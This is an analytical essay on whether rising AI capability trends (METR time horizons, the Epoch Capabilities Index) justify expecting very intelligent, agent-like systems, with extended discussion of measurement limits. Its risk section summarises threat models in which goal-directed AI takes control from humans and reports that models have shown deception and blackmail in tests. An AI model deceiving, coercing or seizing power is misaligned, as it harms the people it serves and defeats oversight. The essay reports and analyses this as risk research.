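# Does the trend in AI capabilities by itself justify expecting very intelligent, agent-like systems?

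## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work for which people ordinarily have to think. The best known today are large language models: developers train them on enormous bodies of text and then shape them to answer questions, write software and run errands on a computer. They have improved fast. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), recalls that three years earlier such systems struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code, whereas some of the strongest engineers he knows now hand over almost all their coding to them. (He heads Anthropic, a company that builds and sells these models, so he sees a lot and also has an interest in the story.)

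The trend argument is that continued improvement in intelligence, ingenuity and agency will eventually produce very intelligent, agent-like systems. Some people then make the risk inference, concluding that the risks are large, possibly catastrophic. Neither has a standard statement. Writers on AI risk tend to give the trend a paragraph or two before moving on to something else, and critics usually address one part of it, so the version below is a reconstruction from those pieces.

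### Extending a curve

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by extending a fitted curve beyond the data. The forecaster takes measurements of some quantity at several dates, picks a family of curves (straight lines, say, or exponentials), finds the member of the family that passes closest to the points, and reads off its value at a later date. For exponential growth the forecast hangs on two numbers. If the quantity stands at h₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it stands at

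h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

and it reaches a target level H after d · log₂(H/h₀) months. With a doubling time of six months, five years hold ten doublings and the quantity grows about a thousandfold. With a doubling time of twelve months it grows 32-fold. A modest error about the rate becomes a huge one about the level.

This procedure uses no information about causes. If a child who grew six centimetres a year between the ages of four and ten kept growing at that rate, they would be more than three metres tall at forty. People reject that forecast because they know roughly how human growth works, which they could not have learned from those six years of measurements alone.

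### Intelligence, ingenuity and agency

Intelligence here means competence across many kinds of cognitive task. A program that beats every human at chess and can do nothing else has little of it. Ingenuity is the ability to find good solutions that are new, including where no quick check of success exists. A proof of an open theorem would count, and so would a research strategy whose merit only shows years later. (The physicist David Deutsch's notion of creativity, which The Deep Dish's *AI doom* borrows, is narrower: the ability to come up with new explanatory knowledge.)

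Agency means acting over many steps towards a goal, and it comes in degrees. A system that works through an assignment for an afternoon and then stops has some agency, but much less than one that pursues a goal across situations nobody prepared it for. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* defines a related term, goal-directedness, as systematically choosing actions that make some states of the world more likely than others.

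A system can have intelligence or agency without having much of the other. The Deep Dish gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which solves problems that few people could do in their heads but has no agency, and an amoeba, which acts in the world but has very little intelligence. The distinction also affects what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI of roughly human breadth. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that a system might excel across many cognitive domains, and so count as AGI on an economic definition, while lacking the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers.

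### The premises

With these terms fixed, the trend argument runs as follows.

1. The measured performance of AI systems has risen steadily.
2. The measures track intelligence, ingenuity and agency.
3. The rise will continue.
4. No ceiling lies below very high levels of these properties.
5. The three properties rise together, in the same systems.

Therefore very intelligent, agent-like systems will eventually exist.

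Premise 1 is only about scores, so the argument needs premise 2 to connect them to intelligence. Scores can rise because systems have become more intelligent, or because developers trained them on material that resembles the test. In the second case, premise 1 is true but does not support the conclusion.

Premises 3 and 4 are separate claims, because a rise can continue forever without reaching a given level. Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never stop, but their sum never passes 1. AI systems could likewise improve every year and stay below some fixed level, so the argument must also assume that no such limit lies below the level of capability it predicts.

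Premise 5 matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests, because both trends could be real without any single system being a very intelligent agent. One line of systems might do brilliant science when asked, while another runs errands for weeks but reasons rather badly. *The simplest case for AI catastrophe* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects this picture of a great scientific mind with a stupid planner on top, but states this as an expectation and gives little argument for it. What Amodei calls "powerful AI" combines both abilities by definition, since it is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can complete tasks that take days or weeks on its own. In forecasting its arrival, he supports the agency half with a remark that a variety of agentic tasks show similar rates of improvement.

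Many authors ask less of the extrapolation than the full conclusion. One common use is against the habit of treating AI's present skills as a fixed list. People often plan as though AI will get better at coding and at assisting with research but will never learn, for instance, long-range strategy. That looks like caution, yet it is a forecast, and the record gives it little support: coding itself was missing from the list a few years ago. The plainest extension of the past is that systems will go on acquiring skills they now lack. (Which skills, and in what order, the extrapolation leaves open.)

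*The basic case for doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the trend to shift the burden of proof. GPT-5 came only a few years after GPT-2, an early language model that the post calls wholly unusable. The post asks what would justify extreme confidence that the coming decades won't produce a system as far beyond GPT-5 as GPT-5 is beyond GPT-2. This is a good question for anyone who is certain that no such system can be built. It requires only that premises 3 and 4 have a fair chance of being true, so it supports only the weak conclusion that very intelligent systems are a real possibility.

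### What "alone" could mean

Whether the trend *alone* justifies the expectation depends on how much we count as part of the trend. On the narrowest reading, the evidence is only a set of data points and their regularity, and premise 3 rests on the assumption that what has risen for a decade will probably keep rising.

A fuller version of the argument also explains what drives the trend. Amodei points to scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. He also describes a feedback loop in which AI now writes much of the code at Anthropic, which speeds up work on the next generation of AI. *The simplest case for AI catastrophe* adds that companies and governments will pay for systems that can plan and act by themselves because they expect enormous economic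 and military gains.

The fuller reading gives much better grounds for a forecast, because a forecaster can examine whether each driver will last. But each driver is also a further premise that can fail. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "largely assumes" that the current course of investment and improvement will persist. They list several things that could end it, including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation, none of which would show up in the fitted curve beforehand.

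Some support for the premises does not come from the trend on either reading. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI safety, argues that human intelligence came from evolution, which cannot plan ahead, so machines may well surpass human intelligence as bulldozers surpass human muscle. This argument bears on premise 4 and may be sound, but it would be just as good if AI had made no progress in thirty years, so anyone who relies on it is no longer arguing from the trend.

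### "Eventually" and "within a few years"

The conclusion as stated has no date. Other versions have one, and the two kinds of claim lean on the premises quite differently.

| Premise | For "eventually" | For "within a few years" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores have risen steadily | Hardly needed; it is enough that progress is possible | Needed, with a rate regular enough to fit |
| 2. The measures track the three properties | Needed loosely, if at all | Needed, and somebody must say which score amounts to "very intelligent" |
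| 3. The rise will continue | At any pace, with pauses, so long as the gains do not dwindle towards a limit | At about the measured pace, or faster, for the whole period |
| 4. No ceiling below very high levels | Needed | Needed |
| 5. The properties rise together | They must meet in one system at some time | All must arrive in time, so the slowest sets the date |

In his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris gives a version of the argument that doesn't predict when such systems will arrive. He makes three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their machines, and that humans are not at or near the peak of intelligence. He says the rate of progress does not matter, because any progress is enough; "We just need to keep going." He thinks people will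 keep going because intelligence is so valuable that only something on the scale of a civilisation-destroying catastrophe would stop the work for good.

Harris's argument is only barely a trend argument. He fits no curve and cites no rate, and his case rests mainly on motive and physical possibility, with observed progress as little more than an illustration. The argument also has the gap described above, since "any progress is enough" is false if the gains shrink fast enough. His assumption about the peak only partly closes that gap, because even if minds far above the human level are possible, the methods people actually use may not produce them.

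Amodei writes that if the exponential continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI surpasses people at nearly every task. He grants that it may not continue, and sees a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. This claim depends on the measurements. Unlike Harris's "eventually", it would also be refuted if enough years passed without powerful AI. *The simplest case for AI catastrophe* falls between the two. It appeals to trends and expects the systems relatively soon, but leaves open whether that means three years or thirty.

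A forecast's date also depends heavily on what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are 69 years apart even though the two targets sound similar.

### The risk inference and the basic case for AI risk

Suppose the trend argument succeeds. Nothing about danger follows yet. The risk inference needs a premise of its own:

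6. Very intelligent, agent-like systems would be dangerous by default, that is, unless people take special measures to make them safe.

Premise 6 is the main business of a better-known argument. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets that argument out before attacking it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). Her outline has three steps:

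- If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
- If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems aim at will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
- If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems could take control of it from humans, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

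Each step is conditional. The basic case assumes that somebody will build superhuman AI, and AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace wrote the outline, lists this among the assumptions in its later version. The trend argument would supply the missing support for that assumption.

Both arguments address agency, but in different ways. Grace's outline gives three reasons to expect it. First, goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, because a system that can work out how to achieve an objective saves its owner from having to do so. Second, training may produce goal-directed systems even when developers do not intend it. Third, according to "coherence arguments", a system with somewhat inconsistent preferences has reason, by its own standards, to make itself more consistent, and so more strongly goal-directed.

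Someone who relies on the trend argument infers from the past performance of AI systems that future systems will be agents. *The basic case for doom* argues in two sentences that AI systems have been performing longer and longer tasks, and that a superintelligence that understood the world and could perform very long tasks would be an agent. The implied measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. The post also appeals to incentives, as does *The simplest case for AI catastrophe*, which says they are perhaps more important than the trend.

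That ranking seems right. The record consists of systems carrying out tasks that people gave them, which is the weaker sort of agency, while the second step of Grace's outline concerns systems that themselves prefer some outcomes over others. A system with either sort of agency could have a long task horizon. Grace herself doubts that even the reasons she lists favour the dangerous kind of goal-directedness.

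Rough numbers show how much the trend could contribute to the case for AI risk. *The basic case for doom* puts the chance of superintelligent AI in the next decade at 50%, the chance that it will be agent-like at 60%, the chance that people will fail to give it the goals they want at 30%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone or do something similarly terrible at 70%. The product is about 6%. If the trend established with certainty that superintelligent, agent-like AI would arrive within the decade, the first two figures would rise to 100% and the product to an alarming 21%. Whether the risk is higher or lower than that depends on the last two estimates, about goals and power, which the capability trend can't settle.

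Amodei also separates these steps. He is confident about the trend, but he denies that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". He worries because models have shown behavior such as deception and blackmail in tests, and because developers have poor control over what training produces.

Another argument for the risk does not assume agency, so it does not need premise 5. *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* argues that intelligence has already given humanity nuclear and biological weapons, so vastly more intelligence will produce more such things, faster, regardless of whose goals it serves. The essay concedes that this depends on AI not favouring defence over attack, and that there is some reason to think it will favour defence.

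## What do the measured trends show?

Most of the evidence for premise 1, that measured performance has risen steadily, comes from two long series of measurements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task each model can complete. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines the results of many tests into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

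### From task times to a time horizon

Most tests of AI produce a percentage of correct answers. This percentage is hard to relate to practical work, and it stops rising once models get nearly everything right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes measuring ability by the time tasks take humans. Some support comes from METR's post of the same title (2025), which reports that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. The post also reports that AI agents often have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step.

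The procedure has four steps.

1. METR asks people with relevant skills to do a set of tasks, and times them. The tasks range from small operations on a computer to software engineering and machine-learning research. Where METR has no timings, it estimates how long a person would take.
2. It sets AI models to the same tasks, with software that lets them use tools. Each model gets around eight attempts at each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
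3. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the human time at which that curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

The curve in step 3 is a logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p(t) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

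Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. The formula simplifies to p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which equals one half when t = h. Because of the logarithm, METR assumes that each doubling of human time, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two, makes a task harder for the model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this close to true except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises.

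An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model attempts tasks of five lengths, many times each.

| Human time for the task | Observed success | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 52% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 19% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 6% |

A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 passes close to all five points, so the 50% horizon is one hour. For the 80% horizon, we solve 1/(1 + t/60) = 0.8 and get t = 15 minutes. When β = 1, the 80% horizon is always a quarter of the 50% horizon. A flatter curve widens the gap. With β = 1/2, the 80% horizon would be a sixteenth of the 50% horizon.

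The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task. The model may finish in minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work before it breaks down. A model with a one-hour horizon can also fail at shorter tasks. The model in the example fails about one in five tasks that take a person fifteen minutes, which would be a poor record for an employee.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

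METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January of that year, re-estimated the horizons on a larger suite. METR had raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The first five rows below come from that release. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview is from the newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. (The Claude models are Anthropic's; the other three are from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.)

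| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
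| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | roughly 16 hours | none given; METR warns of noise |

To calculate its intervals, METR repeatedly draws a random set of tasks and attempts from its own data and refits the curve, then takes the range that contains 95% of the results. The interval is a rough estimate of how much the horizon might have differed if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind.

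The rise is far larger than this uncertainty. Even if GPT-4's true horizon were at the top of its interval and Opus 4.5's at the bottom, the horizon would still have grown about 25-fold in under three years. However, the intervals for o3 and GPT-5 overlap a good deal, so the ranking of two recent releases is not very reliable.

The measurements are much less precise for the most capable models. Up to Opus 4.5, the top of each interval is at most a little over four times the bottom. For Opus 4.6 it is about thirteen times, a span of nearly four doublings. METR needs tasks on both sides of the point where success crosses 50%, and it has too few that Opus 4.6 fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the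 31 longest tasks in the January suite and estimated the rest.

The January figures for the newer models are also somewhat too high. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) described a mistake in the fitting procedure's regularization, a penalty that keeps a fit from running to extreme values when data are scarce. Fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. (Lee's figure for Opus 4.6 dates from after the fix.) A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, which matters when quoting a particular model's horizon but makes little difference to a rise of six doublings or more.

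### Doubling times

METR estimates the growth rate by plotting the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fitting a straight line through the frontier models. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The January 2026 release gives three different doubling times, depending on where the line starts.

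| Line starts in | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite | Growth per year, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The 2019 line in the third column still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR did not run those models again. The last column is arithmetic from the third.)

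These rates lead to very different forecasts. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the 2019 line gives about 19 hours after one year, or half a working week. The 2024 line gives about 93 hours, more than two working weeks. A forecast therefore depends on which trend is assumed to continue, and the data are not enough to decide between them.

There is some evidence for using the later starting dates. METR notes that the line from 2019 fits the new estimates slightly less well than it fitted the old ones, as one would expect if growth had sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, interprets the release as showing such a speed-up and puts growth at about tenfold a year, against about threefold before 2024. However, only 11 models in the January release were state of the art, and a line that starts in 2024 rests on even fewer, so one or two unusual models can tilt it. METR gives a 95%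 interval for the doubling time since 2023 (107 to 161 days) but none for the doubling time since 2024.

The choice of tasks also affects the rate. Between the second column and the third, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because METR changed its set of tasks. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower, while those of the newer GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were 55% and 11% higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so a slightly different underlying trend. It also switched the software in which the models run, but found that this accounted for only a small share of the changes.

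The growth rate is nonetheless more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without METR's assumption that the human times are exactly known. METR had averaged the successful human attempts at each task and ignored the failed ones. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that scales every human time by the same factor also scales every horizon by that factor, which moves all the points on a logarithmic chart equally and leaves the slope unchanged. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced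 such an error by having stronger people work on the harder tasks, which the public data cannot rule out.

### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026 the suite had become too easy. METR responded on 20 November with an update on publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The team also concluded that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

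*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one. Some of the added tasks call for judgment, and models did much worse on them. On the main trend, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

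A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. That falls between the January rates for lines starting in 2023 and in 2024. METR's original chart had a doubling time of seven months, but both news articles give it as four, which makes the new figure look like a slight acceleration. Four months is closer to METR's later estimate for the period since 2023. The new rate can be compared only roughly with any of the older figures, because the suite has changed again and the press accounts give no starting date for the new rate. The update does support the conclusion that fast exponential growth continued on METR's measure through most of 2026, at levels where the old suite could no longer detect it.

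These results still come from a test, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports its agents' success rates on real research tasks from its own staff. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The trend is upward, like METR's, but the success rates are much lower than METR's results would suggest. A model with a 50% time horizon of a working week should succeed at well over half of tasks this short.

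### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI answers a problem that every single test has. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, is informative only while models get some of it right and some of it wrong. Early models score near zero on a hard benchmark and recent ones near 100% on an easy one, so no single benchmark can cover ten years of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale, on which Epoch AI bases its index. The model has one equation:

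score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- m is an AI model and b is a benchmark.
- score(m, b) is the fraction of the benchmark that the model gets right, between 0 and 1.
- C_m is the model's capability, a single number that applies to every benchmark it takes.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a large α_b, and scores on it shoot up as soon as models reach its level. One with a wide spread of difficulty has a small α_b.
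- σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve.

When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The approach resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to place pupils and exam questions on a common scale.

The published capability values are 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On WinoGrande, an easy benchmark of everyday reasoning with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the equation predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and slope 4, it predicts 3% for GPT-4 and 65% for GPT-5. The same 1.05 gap in capability therefore produces a 10-point gap in predicted scores on WinoGrande and a 62-point gap on the hypothetical benchmark.

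To find the numbers, Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and had a computer search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together reproduce those scores most closely. Two models need not have taken the same test. If A and B both took one benchmark, and B and C both took another, then B links A to C. The zero point and the unit are conventions. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all predicted scores unchanged, so the team pinned the scale to WinoGrande. (The published ECI rescales these values to make them easier to read.)

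Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities of AI models without using their release dates or the computing power that went into them. When they plotted the estimates for frontier models against release dates, they found a roughly straight line. It rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Epoch AI estimates that scores on the rescaled index have risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its internal version of the index, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The Russian technology site iXBT reports both figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The estimates cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so the gap between them is weak evidence that the rise is accelerating.

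One company's series shows a much sharper change. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR cautioned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The index also covers only one developer, not the whole field. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the speed-up in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with the frontier. If so, the frontier itself could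 have advanced steadily throughout.

### Do the two series agree?

At first sight they seem to describe different kinds of growth, since the ECI rises along a straight line and the time horizon rises exponentially. The difference comes from the units. Ho and colleagues found that capability in their raw units predicts METR's horizon through the formula

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C_m − 4.58)

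Adding a fixed amount to C_m multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, so if the index rises steadily, the horizon doubles at a constant interval. The formula gives a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5. METR measured 2.3 hours on its original suite and later 3.6 hours on the new one.

The team fitted the relation on about 60% of the models with both numbers and tested it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

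A rise of 0.55 units a year then implies that the horizon doubles about every four months. (The paper's main text gives five months, but a footnote gives four, which matches the formula.) Naam reports a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponds to a rise of about five points on the published index. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double every 4.3 months. At 16.4 points a year, it would double every 3.7 months, which is close to the 3.6 months reported for METR's November update.

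This agreement is some evidence that the trend is not confined to METR's suite, which consists largely of software work. The index draws on dozens of benchmarks that other people wrote for other purposes, and it has risen at a matching pace. But the two series are not fully independent, because the conversion between them comes from METR's own measurements and both rely on tasks with a definite score. If tests of that kind overstate progress in general, both series will overstate it.

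### Breadth, sustained action and ingenuity

The trend argument is about intelligence, ingenuity and agency, and each series bears on only part of that.

The ECI is mainly evidence about the breadth of a model's intelligence. Its benchmarks include advanced mathematics, graduate-level science questions, programming and image interpretation, and a model cannot reach a high score by excelling at only one of them. The averaging hides some unevenness. Claude models do better than their overall capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. A high score also does not mean that a model is competent at a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on actual work from Epoch AI, and neither met the standard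 for an employee.

Time horizons are evidence about sustained action, the weaker sort of agency. To finish a task that takes a person a day, a model usually has to plan, use tools, notice its own mistakes and recover from them without help. Since METR sets every task, a long horizon is not evidence of the stronger sort of agency. A task's length can also reflect its difficulty. Some tasks take a person eight hours because they have hundreds of steps and others because one step is very hard to work out, but both count the same toward the time horizon.

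Capability on the index predicts the horizon very well, so breadth and sustained action have risen in the same models, which is part of premise 5. The correlation makes the evidence for this look a little stronger than it is, because newer models are better at nearly everything and almost any two measures of AI will rise together over several years. It would be better evidence if, among models released at about the same time, those with broader competence also had longer horizons.

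Neither series measures ingenuity directly. Some of the benchmarks probably demand a good deal of it, such as FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. But a score records only whether the answer was right, so a routine solution and a brilliant new one earn the same mark. Benchmark writers also generally know the answers or can check them quickly, which excludes the problems where ingenuity matters most. A developer could raise both series for years just by making models more reliable at things people already know how to do.

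## Can these measurements be extrapolated?

Anyone who claims that AI is improving quickly, or faster than before, has to know how much better one system is than another. A ranking puts GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4 but doesn't give the size of the gap, and the slope of a trend line depends on the sizes of the gaps. Supporting the claim therefore requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. On the Celsius scale, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

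Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability. He separates two steps, one from a score to whatever the test measures and another from that to the ability people care about. "A is better than B" will usually hold even if both steps are imprecise, but "A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C" requires both to be nearly exact. Lewis thinks they are far from exact, so every existing measure may rank the models correctly while exaggerating some gaps between them and understating others.

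Test scores aren't proportional to ability. A pupil who gets six questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than one who gets four. With AI, either early or late gains in a score could matter more. An autopilot that works 95% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value lies in the last few percentage points. For a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding may matter more than all later improvement.

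Elo ratings, which come from chess, do better in one respect. They turn the difference between two players' ratings S_A and S_B into a chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means a 64% chance of winning at any level of play, so equal gaps in rating represent equal odds of winning, but not necessarily equal differences in ability. Lewis gives the example of two workers, one of them 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will choose the more productive worker almost every time, while one who only notices differences of 50% will choose almost at random. If the workers were rated on these choices, the more productive one would be far ahead in the first case and about level in the second, even though neither worker had changed.

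### Where the ECI gets its intervals

The ECI's intervals come from an assumption about the shape of σ, the S-shaped function in its equation. This link function converts the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into an expected score, and the fitting procedure uses it in reverse to turn scores into gaps. For example, the scores of four successive models on one benchmark could be converted into gaps with either the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses or a straight line.

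| Score | Gain over the previous model, logistic link | Gain over the previous model, straight-line link |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | | |
| 73% | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| 88% | 1 unit | 0.65 units |
| 95% | 1 unit | 0.31 units |

Progress is steady with the logistic link but has slowed by more than two thirds with the straight line. We can't tell from the data which is right. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried both kinds of link on their benchmark results, and the fits were practically indistinguishable (R² of 0.864 for the logistic and 0.868 for a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%).

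Lewis regards this as a fairly minor problem. The choice of link changes the gap between two neighbouring models much more than it changes the overall picture. He is more troubled by the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. That is a lot to assume about tests of geography, coding and mathematics written by different people. Without that assumption, the fit determines only the order of the models.

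### Benchmarks that follow the models

Researchers write benchmarks to tell current models apart, so they soon stop using a test if all models score 0% or all score 100%. The benchmarks therefore change along with the models, and this can create a trend or a change in a trend.

An index of AI capabilities can show progress speeding up even when the models are improving at the same rate as before. Suppose models improve steadily, by one point a year in factual knowledge and three points a year in reasoning. An index that gives knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20% rises 1.4 points a year. Then researchers become interested in reasoning and write many new tests of it, so that reasoning gets 80% of the weight. The index now rises 2.6 points a year, nearly twice as fast.

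Lewis suspects that something like this happened in 2024, when both the ECI and METR's time horizons seemed to start rising faster. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived at about that time, and so did many benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. When he reran Epoch's code, he found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. In METR's suite, the shortest tasks come from one collection and most of the rest from another, and the acceleration starts roughly where models move from the first to the second. The same distortion in both sets of tests may explain why both measures show a speed-up.

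This evidence is far from conclusive, as he says. The newer benchmarks may really be sharper, in which case the index already accounts for that and the acceleration was real. But the agreement between the series supports an acceleration less strongly than it first appeared to.

Current claims about pace face the same difficulty. METR's finding that Anthropic's internal index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 led it to conclude, in words that The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes, that benchmark scores suggest "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". Let E be the index and suppose that true capability is some increasing function f(E). Then capability grows at the rate

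f′(E) · dE/dt

and the true speed-up is 1.9 multiplied by the ratio of f′ in the later period to f′ in the earlier one. If a point on the index now represents half as much capability as it used to, there was no speed-up at all. If it represents twice as much, the speed-up was nearly fourfold. The index contains no information about f′.

Faults in benchmarks also distort trends. As Lee explains, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. This limit makes the rise from GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023 to GPT-4.1's 90.2% in 2025 look like a stall. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.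 The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores while the faulty tests lower them.

### One step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Time horizons seem to avoid these difficulties because hours are a proper unit with a true zero, but it is unclear whether hours of human work are a proper unit of *capability*. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in January 2026, and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

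- Counted in hours, the horizon grew by 400 minutes in one step. That is more than the 320 minutes that all earlier progress in AI had produced.
- Counted in doublings, the step was about 1.2, compared with 6.5 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

(The two figures fall on either side of METR's correction to its fitting procedure. Lewis uses 293 and 719 minutes, which appear to be the corrected values for both models. They make the step slightly larger, at 1.3 doublings.)

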